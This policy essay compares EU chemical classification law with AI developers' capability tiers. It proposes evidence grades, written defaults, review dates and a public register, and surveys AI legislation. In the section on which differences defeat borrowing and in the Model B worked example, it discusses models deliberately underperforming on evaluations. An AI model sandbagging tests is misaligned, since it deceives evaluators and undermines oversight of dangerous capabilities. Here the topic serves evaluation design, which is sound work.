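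Following good laboratory practice rules doesn't guarantee good science. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticises how US and European regulators assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The regulators gave special prominence to two industry-funded studies that followed the rules, and much less weight to many independently replicated studies that didn't. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, wrote that the rules were originally meant to make fraud less likely by setting standards for record-keeping. An AI developer could likewise keep excellent records of a test that measures the wrong thing.

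### Speed and recall

A harmonised chemical classification can take four or five years, and by then a developer will have replaced a model several times. Microsoft found that strict testing before release, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, gives strong assurance but adapts slowly. In chemical law, however, the slow part is making one decision that binds everybody. A supplier can apply the same criteria to its own product before launch, without waiting for the EU to decide.

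AI evaluators also have far fewer products to assess. The OECD counts around 1,000 new chemicals entering the market every year, though the forever chemicals essay calls the set of chemicals "reasonably finite". Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that more could do so if better algorithms make such models cheaper to develop.

Correcting a mistake can be easier with AI than with chemicals, because a developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, while a chemical supplier has to track down drums it has already sold. But once someone publishes or steals the model's weights, nobody can reliably retrieve every copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called this the "proliferation problem", and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the low cost of spreading a model with the rare materials and complex infrastructure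 that nuclear technology requires.

Like released AI models, PFAS cannot be recalled once they are in rivers and blood. But a ban on making them at least stops the amount from growing, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make another that works just as well.

Under CLP, companies must classify a substance before they sell it. Classifying an AI model just before its sale would be too late if a thief had already copied it or its developer was already using it internally.

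### Two differences that are smaller than they seem

AI developers decide their own risk tiers, and chemical suppliers classify most of their own products. The difference is that lawmakers write the criteria for classifying chemicals, and authorities can enforce them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes independent external oversight as standard practice across high-risk sectors, citing aviation, pharmaceuticals and financial auditing, but suppliers' classification of their own chemicals complicates that claim.

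Chemical data are often missing too. The main US chemicals law, passed in 1976, allowed more than 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) states that Congress clearly wanted the EPA to have enough information to judge these chemicals but gave it no mandate to achieve this. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) states that Congress amended the law in 2016 partly because of long-standing concerns about the agency's position. Even where data exist, they are often indirect. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova) finds that EU regulators still rely heavily on animal tests despite their scientific limitations.

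*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* objects to comparing AI tiers with biosafety levels because experts could list known pathogens at each biosafety level, while AI tiers have to be speculative. Chemical criteria are a closer match because they are meant to work for substances that aren't on any list.

Classification criteria cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of. Drug regulators know to check for liver damage, but Carpenter and Ezell worry that the worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined. Their example is the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Chemical regulators have had the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, the EU added a class for hormone disruptors only in 2023.

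### Which differences defeat borrowing?

A model may deliberately underperform on tests, so developers cannot assume that enough clean results will eventually justify a lower class. Until evaluators can reliably detect this behavior, developers should not treat ten clean results as ten independent pieces of evidence.

A rule that starts leniently and corrects later does not work, at least for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, because published weights cannot be recalled. CLP can leave an untested solvent unclassified and add a class when data arrive. If a model's weights were already public when the data arrived, moving it to a stricter tier would protect very little. A provisional tier still makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers if the weights are secure.

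CLP's formula for mixtures also fails for AI models, because a model's abilities don't add up like doses. The more general chemical practice of classifying a product in the form people will use still applies. For a model, this means testing it with the tools and software an attacker could add.

Intent changes how AI developers can borrow from chemical classification, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. A 1983 report from the US National Research Council, known as the Red Book and cited in the forever chemicals essay, separated judging a danger from deciding what to do about it. A developer could do the same by first assessing how much a model would help a specified type of user, and then choosing safeguards according to who might attack and how. The first step is similar enough to chemical classification that the developer could use the same rules for weighing evidence.

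Speed and the lack of agreed tests are practical obstacles. Developers would need shorter procedures than the EU's and would have to repeat them for each important new version. They would also need common rules for conducting tests. Chemists lacked such rules too, until a scandal forced them to write some.

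## Which chemical rules could AI tiering adopt, and in what form?

Six rules from chemical classification look useful for AI tiers, though each would need changes. A company could put most of them into its own framework without waiting for a law, but no single company could credibly set up the independent committee in the last rule.

### Grade the evidence beside the tier

A model's tier doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. EU chemical law separates known, presumed and suspected carcinogens, and an AI framework could do something similar:

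> The developer publishes each model's tier with a grade for the evidence that the model has reached the capability threshold. The grade is *known* if a controlled study shows that the model gives people like those described in the threshold as much help as the threshold specifies. It is *presumed* if at least two independent kinds of indirect evidence strongly suggest this. It is *suspected* if there is a specific reason for concern but the model may well be below the threshold. It is *by default* if the developer applied the tier only because it had not finished testing.

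Chemical law has no carcinogen category equivalent to *by default*. AI developers need that category because a rule like Anthropic's in 2025 can put a model in the higher tier before anyone has tested it properly.

Suspected carcinogens are exempt from some of the restrictions on known and presumed ones, but an AI model's grade should not affect its safeguards. If a suspected model could have weaker filters than a known one, its developer would have good reason to avoid any study that might confirm the suspicion.

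Developers might grade almost every model as suspected, since that commits them to very little. This seems likely, because more than a year after Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to say whether its models had crossed the lower weapons threshold. But fixed definitions would let an outsider point to a published study and argue that a grade was out of date. A developer that had graded 20 models as suspected and never revised one would also struggle to claim that it was investigating. The rule is a good place to start because it adds almost no work, as the developer must already know why it chose the tier.

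### Record why a model has no higher tier

A missing safeguard is even harder to interpret. ECHA's draft guidance distinguishes a substance that nobody can classify from one that good data have cleared, although neither gets a warning on the label. An AI version could go further and publish the difference:

> For each danger in the framework, a model not placed in the higher tier gets one of three entries: *data lacking*, *data inconclusive* or *cleared*. The developer may use *cleared* only if the model has met the published standard for ruling the capability out. The entry gives the date of the tests and the model version, tools and kinds of user they covered.

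The last sentence is the main adaptation. Without those details, a clearance could mislead people as soon as someone connected the model to new tools.

Under a strict default, no model would be marked *data lacking* or *data inconclusive*, because missing or unclear data would put it in the higher tier. But no developer has applied a strict default to everything. For cyber attacks, Anthropic's entries in 2025 would have been *data lacking*, because it had no threshold to test against. OpenAI's entry for ChatGPT agent would arguably have been *data inconclusive*, because the company thought its tests probably understated the agent's ability.

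If a developer publishes that nobody has tested a model for help with chemical weapons, attackers can read the entry and learn what to try. That is a serious drawback, but attackers can already try a model with little effort, while customers and governments have no easy way to learn which tests the developer skipped. The rule is worth adopting, with an exception that lets a developer keep an entry confidential for up to 60 days while it runs the missing tests, as long as an outside reviewer can see it.

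### Write down the default and what lifts it

EU waste law tells a holder what to look for and what to assume if the search fails. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a written default, but it didn't describe a study good enough to lift it. A fuller version might be:

> The developer applies the higher tier's safeguards to any model that passes the published screening tests, and to any notably more capable model whose testing is unfinished. The safeguards stay until a study finds no significant uplift. Researchers must register the study's main measure in advance and show that the study was likely to detect the smallest uplift that counts as significant. Separate evidence must show that the model probably did not hold back.

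How likely the study must be to detect an effect depends on how suspicious the developer was beforehand. Let *p* be the probability of the capability before the study, *m* the chance that the study misses a real effect, and *a* its false alarm rate. After a negative result, the probability falls to

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

If the lower tier is the better choice only when the probability is below *t*, the largest acceptable chance of a miss is

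*m* = *t*(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *t*)).

Suppose *t* is 2% and *a* is 5%. Suppose also that 20% of novices succeed at a task without the model, and that the developer counts a doubling to 40% as significant. By the standard approximation, the study would then need these numbers of people:

| Probability before the study | Chance of detection needed | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | About 87 |
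| 30% | 95.5% | About 137 |
| 50% | 98% | About 166 |

A large AI company could afford any of these. But in the eight-week laboratory trial of novices, only 6.6% of participants without AI models completed the central tasks. At that success rate, the study in the middle row would need about 540 people in each group. A workable standard would have to use tasks that a fair number of beginners can finish, such as growing cells, though these are a less complete test of whether someone could build a weapon.

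Anthropic used to have something like a fixed standard. According to the change log in its current policy, it replaced prespecified evaluations in October 2024 with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

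That is a good reason not to write particular question sets into a policy, but a much weaker reason against setting requirements for a study's statistical power or the kind of people who take part, which don't go out of date when a benchmark does. This rule is probably the most important of the six, because it gives developers a reason to pay for better studies.

### Infer from related models only on stated conditions

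CLP allows read-across between similar substances if other evidence supports it. For AI, the conditions could be more specific:

> A developer may use one model's results to classify another only if the two share a base model, their later training was similar, and testers put comparable effort into elicitation. A short set of unsaturated tests must also give similar results for both. The entry must cite the original evidence, and an inference alone can't justify a higher grade than that evidence supports. Nobody may clear a model by inference from a less capable one.

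The base model is the result of the first and most expensive stage of training, before the developer turns it into a finished product.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, already has a version of this rule. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that they can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which is judged partly by comparable benchmark results. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe, and gives the other two models similar protections, it has few specific duties left for them.

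This is reasonable when the tested model is the most capable of the three, but an inference from Haiku to Opus would be reckless. Comparing benchmark results also becomes less useful as the benchmarks saturate.

Citing the original evidence prevents a mistake in which adding models to a tier could otherwise look like gathering evidence. Suppose a developer puts model A in the higher tier because it can't rule out a capability, then adds B because it resembles A, and C because it resembles B. The tier now has three models, but the developer has no more evidence about the capability than when it classified A.

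Even these conditions might miss an important difference, because a modest amount of new training data on laboratory methods could give a model a dangerous skill that its close relative lacks. The safest compromise is to let developers infer freely that a model needs more protection, but to let them infer that it needs less only from a model that is at least as capable.

### Set a review date and a standard for moving down

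A provisional tier can easily become permanent if nobody has to revisit it. The EU's AI Act lets some providers ask for reassessment after six months, and a framework could turn that into a duty:

Every provisional entry has a review date within six months. If the date passes without a decision, the register shows the entry as overdue and the safeguards stay. A model may move to a lower tier when the evidence would have justified placing it there initially. Publishing a model's weights requires stronger evidence.

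CLP sometimes requires "conclusive" information before a supplier can use a looser limit. An AI framework shouldn't copy this double caution for models on a developer's own servers, where the developer can quickly restore safeguards if loosening them turns out to be a mistake. Published weights need the stricter standard because the developer can't restore their safeguards after release.

The developer has an interest in moving its own model to a lower tier, so an outside reviewer should check the study first, but should apply the same standard of proof.

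A good trial can take more than six months to run and publish, so a six-monthly review could easily have nothing new to consider, and staff might reasonably prefer to spend the time on the next model. Review dates are still worth having if a review without new evidence can be one line that names any study under way, and if the developer can honestly declare, after two such reviews, that it has no plans to investigate further.

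### Keep a public register and settle disputes

ECHA's public inventory shows where suppliers disagree, and its expert committee gives opinions on proposed official classifications. The AI equivalent might be:

> One public register lists every model's tier, with the evidence grade, reasons and review date. Outside reviewers who disagree may publish their reasons in the same entry. If a qualified reviewer asks for a ruling, an independent committee gives a reasoned opinion within 60 days, and the stricter of the two proposed tiers applies until it does.

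ECHA's committee has up to 18 months to give an opinion, which is far too slow for AI, but an AI committee would have fewer cases. If five developers each released six models a year and each model had entries for four dangers, the register would gain 120 entries a year. If reviewers challenged one in ten, the committee would have 12 cases a year. The reviewers could come from the kind of organisations that would carry out the rigorous assessments of leading AI companies proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

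Even a dozen cases could be too many for a committee without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed framework for the United States, which would require a government body called CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

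Applying the stricter tier during a dispute avoids that problem, but a weak complaint could then lead to two months of unnecessary safeguards. The committee would need the power to dismiss such complaints within days.

Developers could start the register together now, leaving out details that would help attackers or competitors. The committee could start by giving advice, but it would need a law before it could overrule a company, so that power is the hardest part of the six rules to achieve.

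### The rules applied to one model

Suppose a developer is about to release Model B, the successor to Model A. Model A is already in the higher tier for biological weapons because the developer couldn't rule out that it would significantly help people who have basic training. B has the same base model and is somewhat more capable. It passes all five of the developer's screening tests, but so did A and most competitors' models.

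The developer has also run a trial in which 80 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task. Twelve of the 40 with the model succeeded, compared with eight of the 40 without it. The success rate was 1.5 times as high with the model (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 3.27). The developer counts a doubling as significant, but the trial had only about a 50% chance of detecting one. The result is compatible both with the model giving no help and with it giving more than enough help to cross the threshold.

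Passing the screening tests triggers the default, so B goes into the higher tier with an evidence grade of *suspected*. The inference from A can't raise that grade, because A is only suspected too, and tests that nearly every model passes are not strong indirect evidence.

The developer then runs a larger trial with 150 people in each group, which has about a 97% chance of detecting a doubling. This time 32 people succeed with the model and 31 without it, a ratio of 1.03 with an interval from 0.67 to 1.60. If the developer had put the probability of the capability at 30% before the trial, a negative result from a trial this strong would lower it to about 1.3%, below the 2% limit.

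That calculation assumes the model did its best to help. If there were a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hold back throughout the trial, the probability would fall only to about 5%, and B would have to stay in the higher tier. To move it down, the developer would need separate evidence that this chance was below about 1.5%. It is not clear that anyone can produce such evidence yet. If the developer could, the entry would change like this:

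| | At launch | After the larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence | Suspected | Cleared for the version, tools and users tested |
| Reasons | Passed five saturated tests; trial of 80 people inconclusive | Trial of 300 people found no significant uplift; no sign that the model held back |
| Default | Applied because the model passed screening | Lifted because the study met the published standard |
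| Related models | Model A, suspected, same base model | No inference needed |
| Next review | Within six months | Before any major change to the model or its tools |
| Disagreement | One reviewer would grade the evidence as presumed | One reviewer argued that practised users might get more help; the committee supported the move |

The second reviewer's challenge would keep the safeguards in place until the committee gave its opinion. Without the evidence about holding back, the right-hand column would still record the larger trial, but the tier and grade would not change.

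Clearing Model B would also give the developer a reason to reopen Model A's entry. A is less capable and has the same base model, so it could probably move to a lower tier by inference from B's result if it met the other conditions. B's clearance would not carry over to Model C, the next, more capable version, which would have to be tested again.

### What others have proposed

Published AI policies or proposals already include versions of four of these rules. Grading the evidence and recording why a model was not placed in a higher tier are ideas inferred from chemical law, and they have no obvious published counterpart for AI.

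*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for a register. It proposes that national governments require developers to register their most advanced models before deployment and to confirm or update each entry twice a year. Entries would include the results of any tests the developer had run, and developers could group related models into families. Companies using a model would have to check that it was registered, and developers who failed to comply could be fined a percentage of their turnover. The plan includes no licences or mandatory safety standards. The paper cites REACH, the EU's chemical registration law, as one precedent, but proposes keeping most of the register confidential, so it would help regulators more than outside critics.

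The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish their risk thresholds, review their frameworks every year and pay for an annual independent audit. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes a public registry that would list developers but not their models' tiers. Expert panels would advise on licensing the organisations that check developers' safety measures, which is a different task from ruling on a disputed tier.

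The bill would become less protective over time because it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold as algorithms improve but not lower it. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and the House referred it to committee. It will lapse in January, when this Congress ends, unless it passes first.

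The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and others, goes further on tiers. Signatories must justify their risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. They must reassess the whole framework at least every 12 months and explain any changes. The chapter also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data, but applies it to identifying risks, not to choosing a tier. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework, while the public gets summaries only "when needed", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

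Anthropic has adopted parts of the rules on its own. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, analyses similar models together if it can justify the grouping, and asks outside reviewers to give reasons when they disagree. It also thinks it would be best in the long term for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

| Rule | Closest published version | What chemical law would add |
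|---|---|---|
| Evidence grade | None | The whole rule |
| Reason for no higher tier | None | The whole rule |
| Written default | Anthropic's 2025 policy | A standard of evidence for lifting it |
| Inference from related models | The EU's "similarly safe" exemption | A requirement to cite the original evidence |
| Review dates | Twice-yearly updates in McKernon and colleagues' registry | An explicit standard of proof for moving down |
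| Register and committee | Confidential registry of models, or public registry of developers | Public tiers and a committee for disputes |

The five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026 fit some of these rules better than others. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test these models. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process". The fifth principle would use capability thresholds to block models that lack matching gains in safety and security, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

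Someone would then have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and tests near a threshold have usually been inconclusive. A law based on these principles would therefore need a written default for what the government should do in those cases, and probably a way to settle disputes. As Stanton and Parekh describe them, the principles include neither.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic came closer to an answer, and it favoured release. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The government could not have acted merely because it couldn't rule out such a threat. In October, Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*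 (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Other lawmakers also want the federal government to have the power to block models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would create this power, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The draft could affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

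The US government may already be blocking models without a new law. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is being too strict or too lenient. Officials who block models should also have to publish their default and their reasons.
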